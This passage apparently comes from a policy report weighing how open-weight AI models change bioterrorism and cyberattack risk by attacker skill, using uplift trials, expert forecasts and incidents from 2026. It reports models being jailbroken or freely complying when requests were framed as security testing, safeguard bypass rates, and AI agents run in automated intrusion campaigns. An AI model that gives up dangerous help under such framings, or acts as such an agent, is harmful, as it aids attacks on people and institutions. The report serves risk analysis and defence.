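The other main objection is that people lack the practical skill, rather than the information. Fears about amateurs are older than language models. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2008 article's scenario of "practically anybody with an average IQ" making new organisms in a garage, and treats the idea as a myth. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative.

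Two trials from early 2026 gave much better evidence about novices. One tested them at a computer and the other in a laboratory, and the results were very different.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program, and each worked under just one of these conditions. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

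Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also did better than experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them, so the novices were not making full use of them.

Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. So in mid-2025 a novice could apparently get much of this help from closed models, which reduces the marginal risk of open ones.

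*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, not just answer questions. The study randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received training only in laboratory safety and how to use AI. The main measure was how many could complete three tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

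| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three main tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made success less likely. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. Participants said YouTube had been more useful than any single AI model, and the AI group's confidence in the models' help fell during the trial. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about which DNA and materials to use.

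The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they had no dangerous effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the main measure, the uncertainty range includes AI making success up to 2.6 times as likely, which would have put the AI group at about 17%, some ten percentage points above the internet group. So the trial cannot quite rule out a rise as large as the one in the scenario from Righetti, who was one of the trial's senior authors.

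In other ways, the trial made the work easier than a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, avoid detection or combine the separate tasks into one project. But the cell-growing result counts against the emphasis some people place on tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices taught themselves to grow cells using only the internet, although experts had expected this to be difficult without a mentor.

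The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected AI to help much more. Their median prediction was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Among those who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. So five times as many successful novices would only about double the risk, presumably because causing an epidemic requires many other things besides a laboratory skill. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

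Those predictions may prove too low, as forecasts of AI test scores have. The models in the trial are now well over a year old. If open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in biology, as AISI found for hacking, people can already download better models than the participants used. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) also mentions a newer analysis, which argues that people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is and that the latest models can accurately guide a user through making a known virus. Accurate guidance removes one cause of failure in the trial, but a novice must still carry out the steps.

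### Would a smaller attack come first?

Scott Alexander accepts that AI could make bioterrorism much worse but thinks governments would act in time. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that politicians dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would panic and ban open-weight models. He therefore sees little point in using political influence to push for a ban beforehand.

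The historical record gives this some support, since most bioterrorists have been ineffective. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths is zero among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists.

Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack during the short period when AI helps only a little. Righetti's numbers make this a serious problem, because even with the AI coach, lone attackers would succeed in making and releasing a virus only about once every 18 years, and AI could improve enormously in that time. Alexander replies that better AI would also lead more people to try, and that AI-assisted hacking would alarm governments anyway. Failed plots and attacks with simpler agents could also provide a warning.

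A bigger problem is that a ban would come too late for models already public. The argument works best if the model used in the first small attack can't yet help with a large one. The government would also have to find out that the attacker had used AI, and it could hardly infer that from two deaths instead of one.

The argument applies mainly to weak attackers who gradually improve. It is less reassuring about a capable group. Such a group might work in secret until it had a weapon that could kill very many people, and its first attack might be the large one.

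### What trained attackers have done

The deadliest recorded cases involved people with training, money or state backing. Righetti mentions that the government of Rhodesia killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s with its chemical and biological weapons programme. By comparison, bioterrorism killed nine people over half a century.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 letters, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, a lone expert with legitimate access to the agent carried out the deadliest bioterrorist attack in that record. This supports Righetti's assumption that people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack. The case is much weaker evidence about the risk from open weights, because Ivins did not use AI and would have needed little help from it.

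Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known case of a well-funded group. It spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It repeatedly failed to make working biological weapons, then switched to the nerve gas sarin and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995.

Both sides can cite this case. Aum's failure shows that money and committed members are not enough, so a novice with a chatbot should find it even harder. But Aum had already overcome several obstacles that stop novices. It had premises, equipment, people willing to work for years and a proven desire to kill. It mainly lacked competence, which a good AI adviser might supply. Such a group belongs with neither the novices nor the experts, and Righetti's model excludes Aum because it had more than five members.

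Chan and colleagues make a similar point about organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment to turn better information into results. They think states, which can already do so much, would gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter a great deal when combined with a state's specialist staff and private data.

### What AI adds for experts

There is less evidence about experts than about novices. Trials so far have tested experts on written tasks, and no published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps them in the laboratory.

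On written tasks, experts may gain at least as much from AI as novices. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy on questions about biological threats rose by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. One likely reason is that experts can ask more precise questions.

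Experts outside virology might benefit most from AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%. A biologist with laboratory skills but without this specialised knowledge could use such a model to fill the gap. For similar reasons, Righetti estimates that an AI coach would double the laboratory success of people with biology doctorates, but this number is a guess.

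Biological design tools are the other reason to worry about experts, since they could increase the maximum harm an expert can cause. Many are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Among 57 of the most advanced, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Researchers have used the open-weight models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. No published study has used AI to design a new virus that infects humans and confirmed in a laboratory that it works. Making a virus that functions is much easier than making one that spreads well and causes severe disease. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that AI tools at the time had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

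Outsiders have also added virus data to Evo 2, as they did to the first Evo. They fine-tuned it on 110 viruses that infect humans, a group its developers had excluded, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This took expertise and data that a novice would not have, so it supports concern about strong actors more than concern about weak ones. So far, though, it is evidence only that experts can change these tools, not that they can use them to make a worse weapon.

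## Forecasts of AI-assisted cyberattacks by type of attacker

Forecasters have more data on cyberattacks than on bioterrorism, which has only a handful of past cases. Cyberattacks happen every day, and the attackers range from amateurs to intelligence services, so forecasters can start from real figures on gangs, ransoms and repair bills and estimate AI's effect separately for attackers of different skill.

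SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, made the most detailed attempt at such forecasts. In December 2025 it published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

### Nine attacks at five levels of skill

SaferAI sorted attackers with a five-level scale from RAND.

| Level | Attackers | Attacks modelled |
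|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days | Tricking a firm into paying an invoice to the wrong account |
| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding money; stealing passwords to sell |
| 3 | About ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
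| 4 | Leading hacking institutions, such as Russia's Sandworm | Sabotaging a regional electricity network; sabotaging a much larger one |
| 5 | The top hacking unit of a leading state | Stealing weapons designs from a defence contractor |

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. The amateur at level 1 is a low-capability actor. Levels 3 to 5 are organised gangs and mostly state-backed hackers, so they count as high-capability actors, although a ransomware gang is far weaker than a state service.

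For each attack, SaferAI estimated the four numbers in the general formula for expected harm: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. An attack fails if any of its steps fails, so SaferAI calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the individual steps. It took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. For example, a gang attacking a small firm has to break in, run its own code, gain administrator access, spread to other machines, copy the data out and encrypt it, among other things. SaferAI estimated that each step has a 50% to 90% chance of working, which gives the whole attack a 6.4% chance of success.

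Each of the nine scenarios is narrow, so adding up their harms would not give the total harm from cyberattacks. For the attack on small firms, SaferAI started with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. It assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs. It then kept only the gangs that go after small firms, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through a software flaw, which left about ten.

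### From test scores to damage

SaferAI compared a baseline in which attackers have no useful AI with two levels of AI, defined by scores on two hacking tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws in real software. At the lower level, attackers have the best AI of late 2025, which solved about half of Cybench but only 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks that involve finding a flaw. At the higher level, they have an AI that can solve almost everything on both tests. Models have improved so much since late 2025 that the higher level is probably closer than the lower one to the best models of late 2026.

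Nobody has measured how an AI's test score translates into successful crime, so SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates, and nine took part. A typical question was how likely a particular attacker would be to complete a given step of an attack if they had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered again.

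This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to imitate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, SaferAI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values. Each round used only one expert's answers, so that a pessimist's high estimates were not mixed with other experts' answers.

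SaferAI tested the imitation experts on the scenario the human panel had also assessed. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average. The imitations' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were sometimes 70% lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase total damage by much more than the imitations did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. SaferAI calls all its results illustrative and warns against basing decisions on them without further checks.

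### An amateur fraudster and a ransomware gang

AI at the late-2025 level increased expected damage by a larger percentage in the level-1 amateur scenario than in any of the other eight. The amateur sends deceptive emails to get into someone's inbox, then changes the bank details on a genuine invoice. In one real case, a man redirected $470,000 by posing as an employee of a construction company. According to the imitation experts, AI already helped with researching victims and writing personalized emails, which makes the fraud more convincing. The number of attacks also rose more than in most other scenarios.

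This result is weakly supported because neither hacking test measures the ability to deceive people, so the experts had to infer how well an AI writes fraudulent emails from how well it solves hacking puzzles. AI probably helps with such emails, but the estimated size of the increase is little more than a guess.

SaferAI published more detailed numbers for the ten-person ransomware gangs that attack small firms. The values with AI come from the imitation experts.

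| Factor (most likely values) | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves almost all of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $950,000 |
| Yearly damage | $100 million | $260 million | $600 million |

The last row is the product of the others, and it is uncertain. In the full simulation, 90% of the totals with the AI of late 2025 fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion.

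Most of the first increase comes from the chance of success, which rises by about 70%, while the number of gangs rises by 20%. With the stronger AI, the number of gangs has risen by almost 80% and the chance of success has more than doubled. Damage per success hardly changes, because there is a limit to what a small firm can pay and a competent gang already does most of the harm it can. So AI mainly makes existing gangs more effective at first, and new gangs become more important later. For the amateur, a larger volume of attacks matters from the start.

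SaferAI found that no single factor drove the increase in all nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The imitation experts reasoned that an attacker who strikes more often needs more infrastructure and is more likely to attract police attention.

Even if AI increases the harm from amateurs by a larger percentage, stronger attackers can add more harm in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI triples the annual damage from a type of amateur fraud, from $50 million to $150 million, and increases the damage from state sabotage by a tenth, from $5 billion to $5.5 billion. The fraud then adds $100 million in damage, and the sabotage adds $500 million.

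### Why the top and bottom of the scale are harder to model

Expected damage from level-5 spies fell when they had late-2025 AI. The imitation experts thought such tools might mislead a top state service or slow it down. But a service that finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it, so a real fall is unlikely. SaferAI adds that the imitation experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which left out some of the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. The result is therefore poor evidence that strong actors gain nothing from AI.

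The imitation experts expected the AI of late 2025 to give level-4 saboteurs attacking a large electricity network no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. They expected this help from an AI that could solve the hardest test tasks, so a strong actor might gain little for years and then a lot at once.

SaferAI left out hobbyists who attack power stations and other critical infrastructure, because it considered such attacks unrealistic. Its method would also have trouble with them, because it estimates how much AI changes each factor, and there is no baseline to multiply if no hobbyist currently attempts the attack. But much of the concern about weak actors is that AI could let them carry out attacks they can't attempt today. The nine models can be used to estimate an increase in fraud by amateurs, but not the risk that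 amateurs will cause a disaster.

An attacker's skill may also be a poor guide to how dangerous they are with AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic raise this possibility after studying 832 accounts linked to AI-assisted attacks.

### Computer worms and elite exploits

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine whether AI might enable worm attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. They consider worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, because two of these in 2017 were plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion.

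WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which ended the attack after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

They argue that the main obstacle for most people who might want to make such a worm is developing what they call an elite exploit. This exploit has to spread without anyone clicking on anything, let the attacker run code with high privileges on a remote machine, and work against widely used software. Most of the experts and forecasters they consulted agreed that developing one was far harder than the rest of the work.

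The events of 2017 support this. The US National Security Agency had secretly developed advanced exploits, and in April a group called the Shadow Brokers published them. By the end of June, other attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. The exploits were the hardest part, and once these attackers had them, they could evidently do everything else themselves.

### The survey

GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Respondents estimated the risk if AI stopped improving, and the risk if a study at the end of 2025 found that the best AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

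The median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second situation as in the first. The median estimate of total yearly damage from such worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model from attackers' abilities, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would do. The model implies that expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The survey's direct estimates imply a somewhat larger increase. If damage at least doubles and reaches tens of billions of dollars, AI accounts for at least half of it, which is near or above the top of the model's range. The difference may arise because the model counts only the first major attack, while the survey question covered all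 of them.

Like the reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model, the respondents had read an interim version of the GovAI report, so their agreement with its estimate of the scale of the risk is only modest evidence for that estimate.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now think both forecast dates were too late. They don't think any publicly available model has reached the level, because Anthropic has not released Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

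### Why the worm case fits neither side

Moderately skilled hackers working alone gain the most in this scenario. The strongest states gain much less, because some can already write such exploits. A complete beginner might gain nothing, since the survey's condition covers only what moderately skilled hackers can do.

This case partly fits both views. AI gives decisive help to a hacker who could never have written an elite exploit, and one attack can do billions of dollars of damage, as the "few strong" side expects. But the danger grows because AI increases the number of capable attackers in the formula, which is what the "many weak" side worries about, for a kind of attack that was already extremely damaging.

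The number of worms depends on how many of these people would release one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI enables 2,500 of 10,000 moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit. If one in 1,000 of those 2,500 released a worm each year, there would be two or three worms a year, while a rate of one in 100,000 would mean one worm every 40 years.

Halstead and Righetti expect many individual hackers to be willing to carry out AI-assisted cyberattacks. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. These hackers stopped mainly because better security made such attacks too difficult. States have carried out the recent major attacks.

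This is reasonable evidence that the motive exists, but a hacker who develops an elite exploit today would probably make more money, at less risk, by selling it or using it to quietly rob a few rich companies than by destroying data around the world. Three months of full-time work would also put off people who only want to cause trouble. Still, if a few thousand people had the ability, a handful of reckless ones would be enough to make worms more common than they are now.

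Respondents disagreed most about how capable the middle tier of attackers was and how willing states were to attack. More tests of AI models could help resolve the disagreement about capability, but not the one about states' willingness.

### The UK government's forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two forecasts that compare tiers of attackers, but neither gives probabilities or damage estimates. In January 2024, it expected AI to help every tier over the next two years, though in different ways. Less skilled criminals and hackers for hire would gain a lot in phishing because they started from a low level. Advanced uses would remain limited to attackers with expertise, money and good training data. For example, an AI would need to train on high-quality exploits to write malware that evades detection, and the NCSC thought only highly capable states might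 have enough of them.

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still expected that only the most capable states would use AI to its full potential in advanced operations by 2027. It expected most other attackers to adapt commercial and open-source models. But it also expected AI-enabled tools to spread to a wider range of state and non-state attackers, and predicted a growing divide between organisations that could keep up with the threat and those that could not.

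In the NCSC's assessment, the weakest attackers therefore improve most compared with where they started, while the strongest gain the most advanced abilities. SaferAI's estimate of a large relative increase for the amateur fraudster is consistent with the NCSC's view of weak attackers.

The second part now looks less accurate. In 2024, the NCSC reasoned that a state would need its own private data to build an AI that was good at advanced hacking. But Mythos, a company's general-purpose model, is skilled at writing exploits, and anyone with unrestricted access to a model like it could use that skill without having such data. If open-weight models reach that level, moderately skilled hackers could gain an advantage that the NCSC expected only states to have.

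### What multiplying the factors leaves out

When SaferAI presented its work online, a critic objected that treating the factors separately ignores how they affect one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, the number of attacks could increase enormously, but victims who lose a lot of money will invest in better defences, and attackers will run out of easy targets. The critic thought it would be more accurate to ask experts directly how much yearly damage they expect, because they could take these interactions into account.

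SaferAI estimates that, without AI, a ten-person ransomware gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. With the most likely values for late-2025 AI, this rises to about $5 million, or $500,000 per member. Such a large rise in income ought to attract many newcomers, yet SaferAI's estimate of the number of gangs increases only from 10 to 12.

The human experts' partial explanation was that newcomers need more than technical skill, because established criminal organisations choose whom they work with. LockBit, once the leading ransomware service, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. A gang working alone would have to convince victims that its threats were credible. These barriers would slow a surge in ransomware, but amateurs sending fraudulent emails don't face them.

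SaferAI's researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they were fixed. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each link was, and poor estimates might make the results worse. They defended asking narrow questions because experts find them easier to think about. When asked about total damage, each expert may imagine a different situation without anyone noticing. Separate factors also show where the increase comes from, unlike a single total.

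The critic replied that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the total. If experts accept each factor but reject the result, they disagree with how the organisers combined the factors. SaferAI plans to try both approaches, using direct estimates of the total to check the estimates built from separate factors. Halstead and Righetti had already used both and got results of broadly similar size.

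Murray and colleagues describe a third approach, in which researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attack's total resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources each step needs. This fits the objection about profit better, since attacks that need fewer resources are worth attempting against more victims. But it is less useful for an attack like the worm, because most people couldn't write the exploit even with all the resources they have.

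The forecasts leave out how attackers and defenders would react, which matters more for some types of attacker than others. Fraud and ransomware are businesses that repeat the same methods, so attacks are likely to surge and defenders are likely to respond, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. A state that wants to sabotage an electricity network cares less about profit. A worm can do most of its damage within hours, so defenders who have not already fixed the flaw it exploits have little time to react. SaferAI held defences constant partly because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is plausible when the defenders are small firms but less so when they are large software companies.

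### What the forecasts assume about access

SaferAI assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities, either by tricking a closed model or by modifying an open-weight one. Its results therefore show how much risk AI adds compared with a world without it, but not the marginal risk of open weights. SaferAI left out the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access because people could still trick even the best closed models.

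In the ransomware example, AI from late 2025 adds about $160 million a year. If half of the gangs could get the same help from closed models, an open-weight release would add only about $80 million.

Halstead and Righetti assumed by default that developers publish the weights and that no safeguards are in place. They too compared this scenario with a world in which AI had stopped improving, so the added billions are not all due to open weights. They also asked what would happen if the model stayed closed, with safeguards against misuse, or if trusted defenders got unrestricted access four months before the developer published the weights.

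The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough, and some thought that publishing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit. Respondents expected safeguards on closed models to stop mainly less skilled attackers, while sophisticated ones would probably get around them.

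Keeping a model closed would stop moderately skilled hackers only if they couldn't trick it into writing an elite-level exploit. The value of keeping it closed temporarily depends on how quickly people install software fixes. A software company may fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but SaferAI cites an estimate that a tenth of devices may still lack the fix four months after it becomes available.

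## Cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026

SaferAI and GovAI had to estimate how much AI would help hackers of different skill levels. Security companies and government agencies have since described many real attacks in which hackers used AI agents, which are AI models that operate software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these hackers had very little skill. It is harder to tell how much open weights helped them, because several used closed models and official warnings rarely distinguish open models from closed ones.

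### How far behind open-weight models are

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and found it only a few months behind the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

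The research organisation Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.AI, with the best closed models on an index of hacking tests. AISI's estimate in mid-2026 was four to seven months, so the gap does not seem to have closed much during the year, though it is shorter than in 2024. Even a steady gap matters more as models improve, because open-weight models eventually reach the levels at which closed ones first caused alarm.

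Anthropic says that in April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview became the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software flaws from start to finish by itself. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 that August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though leading models still did better.

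Epoch AI also tested what GLM-5.3 could do for an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Software makers often publish a security fix some time before users receive it, and the fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to attack all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing. No safeguards stopped the testers, who had described the work as a security exercise.

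An amateur could not simply have repeated this for $1,000. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments to build a realistic test environment. It spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success. The result is therefore better evidence of what a moderately skilled actor with some money could do than of what a beginner could do. However, if somebody shared a finished set-up, the next person would need far less skill and money.

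Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in this comparison, but SaferAI and Epoch AI also found in their tests that Z.AI's models rarely refuse. Some closed models are not much safer. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

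### The British and American warnings

In September 2026, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, the head of the UK's NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. More flaws were being found, but experts had still not seen a matching rise in the number attackers exploited, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

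Three weeks later, on 24 November, three NCSC specialists wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. This could be consistent with the earlier statements. Hackers who once worked by hand may have switched to AI, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks faster than the total. Agencies also learn about many break-ins weeks after they happen. The NCSC gave no figures, so the size of the rise is unknown.

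The NCSC attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs connect an AI model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack. Most of their makers intended them for authorised security testing. The attackers ran them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer unauthorised access to models hosted by their developers. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

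The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. The tools' advantages were speed, persistence and low cost. An agent can keep trying every way into a network, and most of the attacks the NCSC saw worked because somebody had left one unsecured. The agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

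Artex was the framework that worried officials most. A Chinese security engineer published it on GitHub in the summer of 2026, said in October that criminals were abusing it, and later removed it. By then other people had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet at some point between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

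The FBI issued its first alert about Artex on 13 November. The agency said the tool let people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert, which describes two campaigns. In one, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised a backup service from the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

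The phrase about minimal expertise describes who could use Artex, not who did. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, Greig (2026) reports that both criminals and states used it, and that Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise attack on hackers backed by the Chinese state. Amazon said that Artex let smaller groups run several campaigns at once, which they could not do before. The known users therefore range from small criminal groups to a state, but nobody has published the proportion of each.

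The alert contains the best available evidence about which models attackers use. Artex works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT, but Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the control panels that the FBI knew attackers were running. According to the FBI, this was because these models are fairly capable and cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing.

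DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but this does not show that open weights caused these attacks. Many of the attackers may have paid DeepSeek or another company to run the model for them. If so, they benefited from a cheap service whose provider did not check what they used it for, and a company could offer the same service with a closed model. Open weights probably contributed indirectly, since any hosting company can offer an open-weight model and competition keeps the price low.

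On 5 December the FBI widened its warning. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described Artex as one example of a shift towards "largely automated" attacks, with campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure around the world. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the agents. The FBI did not name victims, give the number of incidents, describe the attackers' skill or list the models they had used. The warning therefore supports the claim that such attacks are spreading, but it does little to show whether weak or strong attackers gain more.

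### Breach reports from Japan and "Black October"

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is nearly eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and hackers did use Artex against Japanese financial institutions.

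But breach reports don't usually include how skilled the intruder was or which AI model, if any, they used. The number of reports can also rise much faster than the number of attackers. In November, for instance, hackers exploited one flaw in the website tool Optimizely and planted malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations. A few attacks on popular suppliers could account for a good part of the Japanese increase.

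Someone coined the name "Black October" that month after a rush of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, a platform for managing code. These were disclosures, not attacks. There is usually a fix by the time a flaw becomes public, so many disclosures in one month may mean that defenders did well. The announcements also don't show how many of the flaws people found with open-weight models.

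Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that the disclosures can still lead to attacks, because each fix gives attackers a hint about the flaw. An organisation that takes months to install updates will be exposed to a growing number of publicly known flaws. Some skill probably still helps in finding new ones. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, was quoted by The Record as saying that AI was making it more likely that "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" would find and exploit flaws at scale.

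Some of that autumn's disruptions may have been unrelated to AI. The FBI's first alert coincided with a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had linked none of these disruptions to Artex or to any cyberattack, and that several had ordinary technical causes.

### A novice and a state-linked group

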